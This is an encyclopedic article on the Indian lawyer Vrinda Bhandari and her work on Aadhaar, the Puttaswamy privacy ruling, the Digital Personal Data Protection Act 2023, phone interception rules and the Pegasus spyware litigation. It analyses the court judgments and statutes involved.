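# Vrinda Bhandari on facial recognition, surveillance and AI regulation in India

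## Bhandari's career and the Aadhaar and privacy cases

Vrinda Bhandari is an Indian advocate who practises at the Supreme Court of India, chiefly on privacy and digital rights. Most of that work concerns the state's power to gather information about people through Aadhaar, phone interception, spyware and police use of facial recognition. Aadhaar is the national identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to identify a person or confirm their identity. Bhandari also writes on these subjects, often with co-authors.

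Bhandari studied at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and won a Rhodes Scholarship in the final year. In an interview that November, Lawships' *Vrinda Bhandari* (2011), Bhandari expressed an interest in court delays and the consistency of judges' decisions. Bhandari then earned a Bachelor of Civil Law and a Master of Public Policy at Oxford. In a profile on The Interview Portal, Bhandari describes research on access to justice, which covers both who can reach a court and the quality of justice they find there. Bhandari returns to this concern throughout the later writing on Aadhaar, much of which is about where a person can go when the system fails.

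Bhandari joined the legal team of one of the petitioners who challenged India's criminal defamation law, according to The Caravan. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016. Bhandari has served as Of Counsel, an outside legal adviser, to the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights organisation, and represents several people in the litigation over the Pegasus spyware, as The India Forum notes. In June 2026, LiveLaw (2026), a legal news service, announced a six-week course taught by Bhandari on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's general data protection statute. The course also compares the Act with European law and covers AI governance.

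Bhandari's exact role in the Aadhaar litigation is less clear. On The Interview Portal, Bhandari describes drafting and filing a writ petition against the Aadhaar Act "in my independent capacity", but does not name the petitioner or the grounds. Mathew (2018), a Business Today reporter, wrote in *Legal framework that governs Aadhaar issuing authority needs overhaul, says NIPFP study* that Bhandari was appearing for one of the petitioners. The senior advocate Shyam Divan opened the argument for the petitioners, according to Law and Other Things' *All you need to know about the Aadhaar litigation*.

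### What Aadhaar collects and why people challenged it

According to the economist Reetika Khera (2019), residents enrol in Aadhaar by giving their name, date of birth and address, along with a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, stores the biometric data in a central database and compares it with that of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody receives two numbers. When a resident later claims a ration or a pension, the office can send the person's number and fingerprint to UIDAI, which checks whether they match, a step called authentication.

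The government wanted Aadhaar mainly for welfare. Supporters relied on figures like the one in The Regulatory Review's *India's Aadhaar Needs Checks and Balances* (2020), which reports that in 2008 more than half the grain in one government food programme never reached the people it was meant for. Many Indians also had no identity document that a bank would accept.

The legal difficulty was that Aadhaar began without a statute. The government set up UIDAI by executive notification in January 2009, and UIDAI issued the first numbers in September 2010, but Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2012. In the Court's 2018 judgment, Justice Ashok Bhushan summarises the petition as arguing that the government, by implementing a mere executive order, was infringing the right to privacy under Article 21 of the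 Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty.

Twenty-nine more petitions joined it over the next six years, according to Ifri, a French research institute. One of the broadest came from S.G. Vombatkere, a retired major general, and Bezwada Wilson, who campaigns against the manual cleaning of sewers. The Wire reported that they relied on Articles 14, 19 and 21 (equality, the basic freedoms, and life and liberty), and asked the Court to order the destruction of all data collected under Aadhaar and to ensure that nobody lost a service for lack of an Aadhaar number. The case record on order.law, *S.G. Vombatkere vs. Union of India Ministry of Finance* (2018), lists the firm K J John and Co for these petitioners, so their pleadings cannot be assumed to be Bhandari's. Other petitioners argued that Aadhaar shut poor people out of benefits, and that the government had wrongly passed the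 Act as a Money Bill, a class of financial legislation that the upper house of Parliament cannot block.

### From the government's denial to Puttaswamy

In 2015 the Attorney General, Mukul Rohatgi, argued before the Court that the Constitution contains no fundamental right to privacy. Had this argument succeeded, it would have removed the main ground of the challenge. Mishra, writing during the hearings, noted that Rohatgi relied on a 1954 decision by eight judges.

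The argument was stronger than its later reputation suggests, because in Indian practice a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one. Eight judges in *M.P. Sharma* (1954) and six in *Kharak Singh* (1962) had refused to recognise a constitutional right to privacy, and the later decisions that did recognise one came from smaller benches. The three judges hearing the Aadhaar case could not resolve this conflict, so they referred it to five judges, who referred it to nine.

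On 24 August 2017, in *Puttaswamy*, all nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right and overruled the two old cases on that point. Many people share credit for the ruling. Business Standard's *Meet the warriors who fought Right to Privacy case* lists Soli Sorabjee, Gopal Subramanium, Shyam Divan, Arvind Datar and Kapil Sibal among the petitioners' counsel whom the judges thanked.

Within a month of the ruling, Bhandari and three co-authors published a close reading of it, *An Analysis of Puttaswamy* (Bhandari, Kak and colleagues, 2017). The paper addresses a problem created by the nine judges writing six separate opinions. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud wrote for four judges, one short of a majority. Only the short order that all nine signed, and any proposition on which at least five agreed, would bind later courts. The order settled that the right to privacy exists, but not how a court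 should decide whether the state has violated it.

### The proportionality test, applied to rations

The co-authors pieced together the proportionality test, under which an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and use means no more intrusive than that aim requires. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's opinion adds procedural safeguards against abuse. The rule requiring families to authenticate through Aadhaar to collect subsidised grain illustrates how each part works.

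**Legality** requires that a law authorise the intrusion. The ration rule would have failed this test before 2016, because the whole scheme rested on an executive notification. Since 2016, Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act has let the government make authentication a condition of receiving publicly funded benefits.

Justice Chandrachud's examples of a legitimate aim include national security, the protection of revenue and the proper use of national resources. Stopping the theft of grain plainly qualifies. In *Governing ID*, a case study for the Centre for Internet and Society from about 2020, Bhandari accepts that the Act's objectives pass this part of the test, but objects that the Act does not clearly define every purpose for which the system may be used.

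The judges worded the proportionality requirement differently. Justice Chandrachud asked for a rational connection between the aim and the means. Justice Kaul asked that the interference be proportionate to the need for it, which is closer to the European rule that the state must choose the least restrictive means. Bhandari and her co-authors are not quite consistent on this point. They first argue that a majority adopted the European standard, then concede that Justice Chandrachud did not adopt it in its technical form.

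The ration rule passes under the looser wording because a fingerprint check makes it harder to collect someone else's grain, but under the stricter wording the state has to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. A government memorandum of December 2017, which Bhandari cites in *Governing ID*, weakens the state's position because it allows shops to use one-time passwords or coupons, or record the transaction in a register, when authentication fails.

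The evidence on how much harm Aadhaar has caused is mixed. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 reported authentication failures as high as 49% in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, though people whose scans fail are not always refused rations. Bhandari also reports a 2019 survey by the consultancy Dalberg, which found that 2.5% of respondents had been unable to get a key welfare service for reasons connected with Aadhaar, and 22% for other reasons. This makes it hard to blame Aadhaar for most exclusion from welfare, but 2.5% is still a great many people in a country of India's size.

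The ration rule does worst on procedural safeguards. The amended Act requires an alternative means of identification when authentication fails because of age, illness or a technical fault, but when Bhandari wrote, UIDAI had issued no regulations specifying the alternative. The Act also provided no appeal or compensation for people wrongly turned away. A court that treated Justice Kaul's safeguards as compulsory would have had trouble accepting these gaps, but as Bhandari and colleagues point out, those safeguards are not part of the majority view.

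### The 2018 judgment

Five judges then heard the Aadhaar case over 38 days and, on 26 September 2018, upheld most of the Act by four to one. According to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three judges, Justice Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

The majority saw the Act as a welfare measure under which people give up "minimal information" for a "larger public interest", as quoted in Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *It's Now Aadhaar with Caveats* (2019). Bhandari's case study identifies three reasons behind the majority's finding that UIDAI collects little information. First, the judges saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in a photograph or basic details such as an address. Second, UIDAI takes only fingerprints and iris scans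 as biometrics and does not record where or why a person authenticates. Third, the law forbids it to collect information about the purpose of an authentication. The majority also held that Aadhaar does not create a surveillance state, as Firstpost's *Changes brought in by SC's Aadhaar verdict come as relief* reported in an evidently disappointed tone.

The same judges approved the Act's passage as a Money Bill, and upheld a clause that retrospectively validated enrolment between 2009 and 2016. They cut the storage of authentication records from five years to six months, and stopped the government from demanding Aadhaar for certain school and entrance examinations. Several of their other orders required new legislation, which Parliament passed in 2019. Bhandari compares the two in *Governing ID*:

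| Subject | What the majority did in 2018 | What Parliament did in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies' use of Aadhaar under a contract (part of Section 57) | Struck it down, because it allowed commercial exploitation of personal data | Deleted Section 57, but let telecom and financial companies verify customers through Aadhaar if the customers agree |
| Disclosure of data for national security, on a Joint Secretary's direction | Struck it down in that form; wanted a more senior official and also a judge | Raised the rank to Secretary; added no judge |
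| Disclosure of data under a court order | Gave the person concerned a right to be heard | Required a High Court judge to hear that person; barred release of fingerprints and iris scans |
| Criminal complaints | Asked for a change so that victims could complain, as well as UIDAI | Let individuals complain about some offences |

The top row has caused the most argument. After the judgment, some lawyers thought that private companies could no longer use Aadhaar, even with a customer's agreement. Others thought that the Act's wide definition of a "requesting entity" still allowed them to. The 2019 amendments largely settled the matter in the companies' favour, and Bhandari concludes that they "effectively restored" private use. Vombatkere and Wilson went back to court, arguing that commercial exploitation of Aadhaar data is arbitrary and violates dignity. Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance*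 still listed their challenge as pending in October 2025.

The government went further in 2023, when it proposed to let private companies use Aadhaar to authenticate people for purposes such as "ease of living". B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, and Swapnil Kothari objected that the wording was vague and might breach the 2018 judgment, as reported in The Wire's *Govt's Plan to Let Private Companies Access Aadhaar Data Has Potential for Mischief*. The electronics ministry introduced rules along these lines in January 2025.

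Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the whole programme. He thought the Act was never a proper Money Bill and that the government had used the label to get around the upper house. In November 2019, another five-judge bench, in *Rojer Mathew*, doubted the majority's reading of the Money Bill clause and referred the issue to a larger bench. Bhandari thought this would probably lead to a re-examination of the Aadhaar Act. In January 2021, however, the Court dismissed the petitions to review the Aadhaar judgment, and Chandrachud (2021) dissented again.

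### Bhandari and Sane against the majority

Bhandari's published criticism of Aadhaar, written with the public policy researcher Renuka Sane, is narrower than the dissent, and much of it came before the judgment. In *Is Aadhaar grounded in adequate law and regulations?*, Bhandari and Sane (2017) built on a privacy framework they had proposed in 2016. They argued that Parliament had left the important decisions to UIDAI, which had then put them off, in effect delegating its powers to its "future self". They counted 51 places in UIDAI's four main sets of regulations where a matter was left to be "specified by the Authority", meaning UIDAI itself, at a later date. One was the information security policy for the central database.

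A longer working paper followed in May 2018, four months before the judgment. Mathew reported that it took no position on whether Aadhaar was constitutional. A reader could therefore accept everything in the paper and still agree with the majority, since a badly run scheme can be lawful.

Even so, the argument about delegation exposes a weak point in the majority's reasoning. The judges found that UIDAI collects little, but the Act defines biometric information to include any "other biological attributes" that UIDAI chooses to add by regulation. They also upheld a provision under which regulations could permit the publication of fingerprints and iris scans, because no regulation yet did so. Bhandari and Sane had warned against this kind of reassurance, which depends on UIDAI not using a power it has. Parliament seems to have seen the problem too, since in 2019 it removed core biometric information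 from that provision.

Several points count against the critique. Bhandari and Sane concede that some of the 51 items are technical standards that no legislature would want to write. The Regulatory Review notes that UIDAI had not used its power to widen the definition of biometric information. And the Act itself bans recording the purpose of an authentication, so UIDAI cannot change that. The majority's reasoning was therefore stronger on surveillance than on how much UIDAI might one day collect.

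The critique is strongest on accountability. UIDAI both runs the database and regulates everyone who uses it. Under the original Act, only UIDAI could start a prosecution for tampering with the database, so it had to choose between staying silent and exposing its own poor security. The Act did not require it to tell people about a breach. Complaints went to a contact centre or to regional offices in eight cities, which had no deadline for answering them.

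The 2019 amendments dealt with some of this. They created civil penalties, an adjudicating authority and an appeal tribunal, and in Bhandari's view they made UIDAI more independent of the government by letting it appoint its own staff. But only UIDAI can ask for an inquiry into a civil penalty, and no independent body supervises UIDAI.

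## Data protection law: the 2016 proposal and the Act of 2023

When Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, India had no general privacy law to fill the gaps in it. That November, *Towards a privacy framework for India in the age of the internet* (Bhandari and Sane, 2016) set out what such a law should contain. The Supreme Court had not yet decided whether privacy was a fundamental right, but Bhandari and Sane saw no reason for Parliament to wait. They pointed out that property is not a fundamental right in India, yet a statute governs when the state may take someone's land.

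### What Bhandari and Sane proposed

India's closest equivalent to a privacy law was Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, along with rules from 2011. These required companies to take reasonable care of "sensitive" data such as passwords and medical records. They did not apply to government agencies or non-profits, and they did not treat a person's caste, religion or political opinions as sensitive. Appeals went to a single tribunal in Delhi, which seems to have decided its last case in June 2011.

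Bhandari and Sane separate privacy against the state from privacy against companies. The first rests on personal freedom, and the main worry is surveillance. The second rests on contract, in which a company tells customers what it will do with their data and they agree or go elsewhere. Bhandari and Sane doubt that this works, because few people read privacy policies and many take the existence of one as a promise that their data are safe. Research they cite found that people disclose more when they feel in control of their information, whether or not they are. Companies therefore face little competitive pressure to protect data, and the state has to step in.

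Bhandari and Sane also answer the objection that only people with something to hide need privacy. Most people draw their curtains in the evening even though they are doing nothing wrong. People can also be harmed without having a secret exposed. If a lender's software gives migratory jobs a low score, and most people in those jobs come from one caste or region, that group will find it harder to borrow even if nobody meant to discriminate. Bhandari and Sane concede that the same techniques can bring customers better services and lower prices.

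Their proposed law builds on nine principles from a 2012 government committee, including notice, consent, security and accountability. It would focus less on limiting what data companies collect and more on limiting how they use it, because phones now gather so much data in the background that collection is hard to police. The table compares their main recommendations with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023.

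| Recommendation in 2016 | The DPDP Act |
|---|---|
| Write privacy principles into the law and tie them to Article 21 of the Constitution | Has no list of principles and does not mention Article 21 |
| Give stronger protection to sensitive data, such as caste, health and biometrics | Has no separate category for sensitive data |
| Bind government and intelligence agencies as well as companies, with no blanket exemption | Binds state bodies, but lets the government exempt them |
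| Collect only necessary data; let people withdraw consent and have their data deleted | Does this, but excuses the state from erasing data |
| Use data only for the stated purpose; build privacy into the design of systems | Limits consent to a stated purpose; imposes no express duty of privacy by design |
| Send data abroad only where they will have equal protection | Allows transfers unless the government restricts them |
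| Give people rights to see and correct their data, to hear of breaches, and to move data to another provider | Grants all of these except the right to move data |
| Create a strong regulator drawn from several professions; compensate victims | Creates a Board that the government appoints; provides fines but no compensation |

Bhandari and Sane wanted regulation to work alongside the statute. They thought industry ombudsmen, which a 2014 draft bill had favoured, were not enough without a separate means of redress. In their abstract they also call for "building public awareness and demand for safeguards", but in the paper they say little more about this than that people should be given privacy notices they can understand.

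### Why Bhandari fears the state more than companies

In 2021 Scroll.in asked Bhandari why people should worry about government spyware when they willingly give their data to Google and Facebook. Bhandari replied, "Facebook cannot come into my house and arrest me." Only the state can prosecute and imprison people, or legally put them under surveillance. Dealings with a company at least involve consent, choice and control, "even if illusory".

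That last concession matters because the 2016 paper gave good reasons to think that consent is often illusory. The argument has to rest on coercion instead, and on that basis it is persuasive, because a company that misuses someone's data can deprive them of a loan or a job but cannot take away their liberty.

The emphasis had changed since 2016, when Bhandari and Sane wrote that the difference between the protections people needed from the state and from companies was "slowly disappearing", partly because governments ask companies for data. Indian authorities made 1,430 requests to Google for user data in the first half of 2010 and 3,087 in the same period of 2015. Bhandari told Scroll.in that police once lacked the officers to follow more than a few people, but that data held by companies largely remove that limit. A weak law on companies therefore also makes the state more powerful.

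Bhandari argues that the law should regulate companies as well as the state. A citizen whose rights the government violates can ask a court for a writ, an order directed at a public body. The Constitution traditionally offers no such remedy against a private company, which is why Bhandari says "we need a law". In a paper for the Pune International Centre, Bhandari (2021) called the existing rules "inadequate and ill-equipped" to deal with companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Bhandari also noted that the Supreme Court had stressed the need for a strong data protection framework in both *Puttaswamy* and the Aadhaar judgment.

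### How the Act works

A committee under B.N. Srikrishna produced the first full draft of a data protection law in 2018. The government introduced a different bill in 2019 and published another draft in 2022, and Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023. The detailed rules followed in November 2025. Many of the Act's main provisions do not start until May 2027, though *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau, prematurely called the release of the rules the "full operationalisation" of the Act.

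Bhandari's known criticisms concern the earlier bills, not the Act or the 2025 Rules. Bhandari teaches the Act and may well have criticised it elsewhere, but the comments on the bills can only be compared with the Act, not read as criticism of it.

The Act begins with consent. A data fiduciary, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, must tell people what data it wants and why, and their consent must be free, specific and informed. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In the Act's own illustration, a patient who lets a telemedicine app read the contacts on their phone has not validly consented to that access, because a doctor does not need it. People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

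Section 7 of the 2023 Act lists "certain legitimate uses" that need no consent, such as responding to a medical emergency. The 2022 draft had called this "deemed consent". According to JURIST's *India’s Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023), the government responded to criticism by changing the name and removing only the clause on public interest.

The broadest of these uses is by the state, which can process data without consent to provide subsidies, benefits, services, certificates, licences and permits. LiveLaw's *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* observes that this puts welfare schemes linked to Aadhaar outside the consent system, and objects that the Act does not require the processing to be necessary or proportionate. The objection is right about the Act, but the 2025 Rules limit such processing to necessary data. This gives some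 protection, though the government can change the Rules more easily than Parliament can amend the Act.

### The exemptions in Section 17

Section 17 of the 2023 Act exempts anyone investigating or prosecuting an offence from most of its provisions, including the duty to seek consent, but they must still keep the data secure (DPDP Wiki, *Section 17*). State bodies in general are not required to erase data they no longer need. For five years after the Act takes effect, the government can also exempt any data fiduciary, public or private, from any provision.

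The most far-reaching exemption, Section 17(2)(a), lets the government name a state agency and exempt it from the whole Act in the interests of India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order. The law firm ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) concludes that a person whose data such an agency holds seems to face a "regulatory vacuum". The agency need not give notice or limit its use of the data to one purpose, and the Data Protection Board has no jurisdiction over it. ELP adds that the 2025 Rules do not narrow the power.

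This is the provision that most clearly fails the test Bhandari and Sane set in 2016. They accepted that intelligence agencies might need different rules, but rejected the "blanket exemption" they found in the 2014 draft bill and the Aadhaar Act because it stops a judge from weighing privacy against security on the facts of a case. In the Pune paper, Bhandari made a similar complaint about the 2018 draft, which exempted processing for state security without judicial oversight.

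That exemption became broader in each later version. The 2018 draft allowed it only under a law passed by Parliament, and only where the processing was necessary and proportionate. Burman (2020) pointed out in *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* that the 2019 bill let the government exempt any agency by order and choose the safeguards itself. The 2023 Act kept the power to exempt whole agencies and dropped the reference to safeguards. Bhandari's objection to the draft therefore applies more strongly to the Act.

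### Demands for information, the Board and the right to information

Section 36 lets the government require any data fiduciary or online intermediary to hand over information. Rule 23 forbids the company to tell the person concerned if doing so would be likely to affect national sovereignty, integrity or security. The section applies only "for the purposes of this Act", but the Seventh Schedule to the Rules includes the state's own use of personal data for national security among those purposes. No judge has to approve a demand. In the 2016 paper, written before this provision, Bhandari complained that the Aadhaar Act left three government officials to review disclosures of data for national security.

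The Data Protection Board investigates breaches and can impose fines of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). It cannot make regulations, and the central government appoints its members. They serve for two years and can be reappointed, a short term that PRS Legislative Research (2023) also notes in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*. The Board replaced the more powerful Data Protection Authority proposed in the 2018 draft. Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2018) summarised a detailed submission to the electronics ministry on that draft in *Response to the Draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*.

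Bhandari and Sane had asked for Board members from civil society, universities and industry, and did not want retired judges and civil servants to monopolise the posts. The Act does not guarantee this mix. More seriously, the Board must also decide complaints against government departments, so members who hope for a second term may have to rule against the government that can reappoint them.

Section 44(3) amends the Right to Information Act, 2005, which lets citizens request documents from public bodies. Previously, an officer could refuse to release personal information, such as an official's disciplinary record, if it had no connection with public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The officer still had to disclose it if the larger public interest justified doing so. Section 44(3) removes those conditions and exempts any "information which relates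 to personal information".

In *The Data Protection Act Is Critical For Privacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that the government is shielding officials from scrutiny with a right meant to protect citizens. Section 8(2) of the 2005 Act still lets a public body release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm, so critics go too far when they call the change a total ban. But refusal is now the default, and a journalist has to persuade the public body to make an exception.

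In 2016, Bhandari and Sane worried that governments were publishing large amounts of personal data without a consistent way to protect privacy. That concern supports careful disclosure, and their proposed framework did not include a general exemption of this kind.

### The case for the exemptions, and Burman's objection

The Press Information Bureau describes the Act and Rules as placing "equal weight on individual rights and lawful data processing". The practical case for exemptions is strong. Police could not investigate a fraud if they needed the suspect's permission to look at the accounts, and an intelligence agency could hardly let its targets inspect their files.

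Defenders of Section 17 can also point out that the Constitution still binds an agency exempt from the DPDP Act. The agency's actions must pass the proportionality test, and, as Bhandari says, citizens can seek a writ against the state. But people rarely go to court over an intrusion they don't know about, and the Act doesn't require an exempt agency to tell them. The need for secrecy is also a far better reason to withhold notice in a particular investigation than to free an entire agency from every rule, including the duty to keep data safe.

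Anirudh Burman, a researcher at Carnegie India, objected to the whole approach of the 2019 bill. He argued that Indian courts had traditionally protected privacy because it served other interests, such as freedom from police visits at night, until they recognised it as valuable in itself in *Puttaswamy*. In his view, the bill followed that change by regulating how everyone handles data, when it should have concentrated on preventing harm to people.

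Burman thought this would be expensive and ineffective. India had an estimated 63.4 million businesses, of which only about 4,000 were large, so most of the cost of compliance would fall on small firms. The new regulator would have to supervise almost the entire economy, although Indian regulators already lacked capacity. The bill also relied on consent, although people do not read consent notices.

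Bhandari and Sane had used much the same evidence about consent to argue for more regulation. They and Burman disagree about which harms the law can deal with after they happen. Burman's approach suits identity theft, where the victim can usually show a loss. It is less suited to a borrower who gets a low score from a lender's software and may never learn why, or to someone who stops visiting a political website for fear of being watched. Burman's point about capacity is harder to answer, because unenforced duties cost honest businesses money without protecting anyone.

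The 2023 Act addressed some of these concerns. It lets the government exempt start-ups from several duties, and it dropped the 2019 bill's power to make businesses share non-personal data. But it did not shift its focus to injury, and it gives victims no compensation. Burman also warned that the state exemption could become a new source of surveillance power and "dilute privacy instead of strengthening it". Bhandari and Burman agree on this point despite disagreeing about how far to regulate companies, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.

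### The challenge in the Supreme Court

On 2 February 2026 Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information activist, challenged parts of the Act and Rules in the Supreme Court. The journalist Nitin Sethi and The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, also filed petitions. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) lists Vrinda Grover among the petitioners' lawyers but does not list Vrinda Bhandari.

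The petitioners attack the exemptions for investigations and national security, which they say will create a "surveillance regime" without safeguards or review. They object to Section 36 because it gives the government no guidance on when to demand information, and to government officials' dominance of the committee that selects the Board. They also say the change to the Right to Information Act violates the constitutional right to know. Finally, they complain that the Board can fine only "significant" breaches, a word the Act does not define. This last point seems less serious, since courts and regulators often have to judge how grave a breach is.

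On 16 February Chief Justice Surya Kant and two other judges issued notice, which requires the government to respond, but refused to suspend the Act. They also referred the case to a larger bench. The change to the Right to Information Act had been in force since November 2025, and a suspension would have affected it most immediately.

A more powerful group of petitioners, the Digital News Publishers Association, challenged the Act in October. It represents 21 publishers, including The Hindu, NDTV (owned by the Adani group) and Network18 (owned by Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group). They complain that the Act has no exemption for journalism. *21 news outlets move SC against Centre's data privacy law* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that they fear reporters will need consent from the people they write about, and that the government could uncover confidential sources by using its power to demand data.

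The 2023 Act has no exemption for journalism, although Parliament had a model in the 2019 bill, which, as Burman recorded, exempted journalism from many of its duties. Without an exemption, a reporter investigating a corrupt official can hardly ask the official for consent, and the official might later demand that the publisher erase the story's data.

The Court heard the publishers on 27 October. Roy and Chatterjee (2026), in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, report that the Chief Justice again declined to suspend the law without hearing the government, but this time issued notice on the request for a stay. The judges stressed the need to balance privacy with press freedom, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reports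 that they listed the petition with the earlier ones for 17 November. It is unclear whether that hearing took place and, if so, what happened. Unless the Court or the government intervenes, Section 17 will come into force on 13 May 2027.

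## Phone interception and the Pegasus spyware case

The government can exempt its security agencies from the DPDP Act, so the main legal limits on their surveillance come from the rules on interception, the state's authorised capture of calls or messages. Bhandari objects mainly that one group of officials approves the surveillance and another reviews it, while the person under surveillance may never find out.

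### From request to review

The Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, can intercept phone calls under Section 20(2) of the Telecommunications Act, 2023, and the interception rules that the government issued under that Act in December 2024. Until 2024, it relied on Section 5(2) of the Indian Telegraph Act, 1885, and Rule 419A of the Telegraph Rules. The basic procedure has changed little.

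The agency asks the Union Home Secretary, the senior civil servant in the home ministry, for an interception order. A state police force asks its own state's home secretary. The Home Secretary gives written reasons for approving the request, and the agency takes the order to the phone company, which sets up the interception. In remote areas or for operational reasons, the head or second most senior officer of the agency can start without approval, but must tell the Home Secretary within three working days and stop if the Home Secretary does not confirm the interception within seven.

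An interception order lasts up to 60 days, and the Home Secretary can extend it to a total of 180. A copy goes to the review committee, which consists of the Cabinet Secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. No judge takes part at any stage. The committee can cancel an order that breaks the rules, but it must meet only at least once every two months, so a 60-day interception may be over before the committee looks at it.

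Section 69 of the Information Technology Act covers information that a computer generates, transmits, receives or stores, and a phone counts as a computer. Rules from 2009 set out a similar procedure, with the same officials in charge. *The Surveillance Law Landscape in India and the Impact of Puttaswamy* (Kakkar, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two laws overlap, but the test for using them differs. Bhandari is one of its eight authors.

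Under the Telegraph Act, the government could intercept calls only in a public emergency or for public safety, and only if it found interception "necessary or expedient" for a listed purpose, such as the security of the state or public order. The 2023 Act keeps both conditions. Section 69 of the Information Technology Act omits the first and adds the investigation of an offence to the listed purposes, without saying how serious the offence must be. As worded, it would let the government read the emails of someone suspected of petty theft even when it could not lawfully tap their calls.

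Kakkar and colleagues doubt that this passes the proportionality test, because surveillance can be expedient without being necessary. They recommend allowing it only after less intrusive methods have failed. The 2009 rules already partly require this, since the Home Secretary may approve surveillance only if the agency cannot reasonably get the information by other means. But nobody outside the government checks whether that condition is met.

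### Whether Section 69 covers Pegasus

In July 2021 a group of 17 news organisations reported that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had used its Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and politicians around the world. Pegasus can take control of a phone without the user doing anything. The reports drew on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, nearly 300 of them Indian. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone was infected, but by the time the first Indian cases reached court, forensic tests had reportedly found Pegasus on about ten Indians' devices.

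The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the reports had no factual basis and that India's checks on surveillance were sufficient. His own number was among the potential targets, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. The government's standard answer was that no "unauthorised interception" had taken place.

Bhandari told Scroll.in that this answer left the important questions open. If an official had authorised the use of Pegasus, the government had not said who, under what power, or whether the review committee had examined the order. An authorised operation could still be illegal if no statute permitted it, and even if it was legal, it could be disproportionate if a less intrusive method would have worked or the agency collected far more than it needed.

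Bhandari (2021) argues in *The Pegasus Case Must be Used to Press for Change* that Pegasus is hacking and that Section 69 of the Information Technology Act does not authorise it. The section lets the government "intercept, monitor or decrypt" information, whereas Pegasus gives its operator control of the whole phone, including the camera and microphone. The Act separately prohibits putting a "computer contaminant" or virus on someone's device, and Bhandari points out that this prohibition has no exception for national security.

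The wording of Section 69 only partly supports this argument. The section covers stored information as well as messages in transit, and the 2009 rules define interception to include acquiring the contents of information by "any means". The government could therefore argue that Parliament specified what an agency may obtain but left the method open, so using spyware to copy a suspect's messages is a form of interception. It could add that hacking is a crime under the Act only if done dishonestly or fraudulently, and that an officer carrying out a valid order arguably does neither.

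This defence is weaker for Pegasus's other capabilities. When an operator switches on the microphone, the phone creates a recording that would not otherwise exist. Lawyers in the Pegasus case also told the Supreme Court that the spyware can plant false documents on a device, which no ordinary meaning of "intercept", "monitor" or "decrypt" covers. Section 69 requires phone users and companies to help an agency get access, but it does not mention breaking in secretly. Bhandari's reading is therefore persuasive for taking over a phone, but more doubtful for reading messages already on it.

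Bhandari also told Scroll.in that surveillance under Section 69 requires a public emergency or a public safety reason, which would be hard to show for a journalist or a sitting judge. This seems to be a mistake. That test applies to telephone interception, and according to the 2023 study that Bhandari co-wrote, Section 69 drops it. The government would still have to act for one of the purposes listed in the section.

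It is harder for the government to show that using Pegasus is proportionate when the target is a journalist, because the spyware exposes confidential sources and family photographs along with whatever the agency was looking for. The case for spyware is strongest when a terrorism suspect uses an encrypted messaging app, because the phone company can supply only scrambled data and there may be no less intrusive way to read the messages.

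### The review committee's workload

In 1997, in a case brought by the People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), the Supreme Court upheld telephone interception under the Telegraph Act. It decided that a judge did not need to approve each order, because review by senior officials was a sufficient safeguard. Bhandari argues that these officials cannot provide that safeguard.

The home ministry disclosed in 2014 that the central government issued an average of 7,500 to 9,000 telephone interception orders a month. Bhandari calculates that a committee meeting every two months would have had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to review each time. A separate calculation, not Bhandari's, gives a committee working 176 hours a month (22 eight-hour days) about 84 seconds per order at the lower figure and 70 at the higher one. A committee meeting for a single eight-hour day every two months would have had less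 than two seconds per order.

These figures are historical, and Bhandari is making a reasonable guess when she says the number of orders has since grown. Under the rules, the committee itself must decide whether each order was lawful, although its staff could sort the orders and pick out the doubtful ones. Its members also run large parts of the government. The Srikrishna committee's 2018 report on data protection called it "unrealistic" to expect proper review in these conditions.

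Bhandari also thinks the law has changed since 1997 because of *Puttaswamy* and the Aadhaar judgment, in which the Court wanted a judge involved in national security disclosures. Bhandari concludes that judicial oversight of surveillance is now a "constitutional imperative". This conclusion goes further than the Aadhaar judgment, which dealt with disclosures from one database and did not overrule the 1997 decision. But the judgment does give a later court good reason to reconsider that decision.

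### Bhandari's remedies and the case for secrecy

As a remedy, Bhandari mainly calls for independent oversight by judges or Parliament. Kakkar and colleagues want a judge or another independent body to approve surveillance before it starts, and independent review afterwards. They argue that these checks would protect people better than the present system, and that the government has not shown they would hamper investigations.

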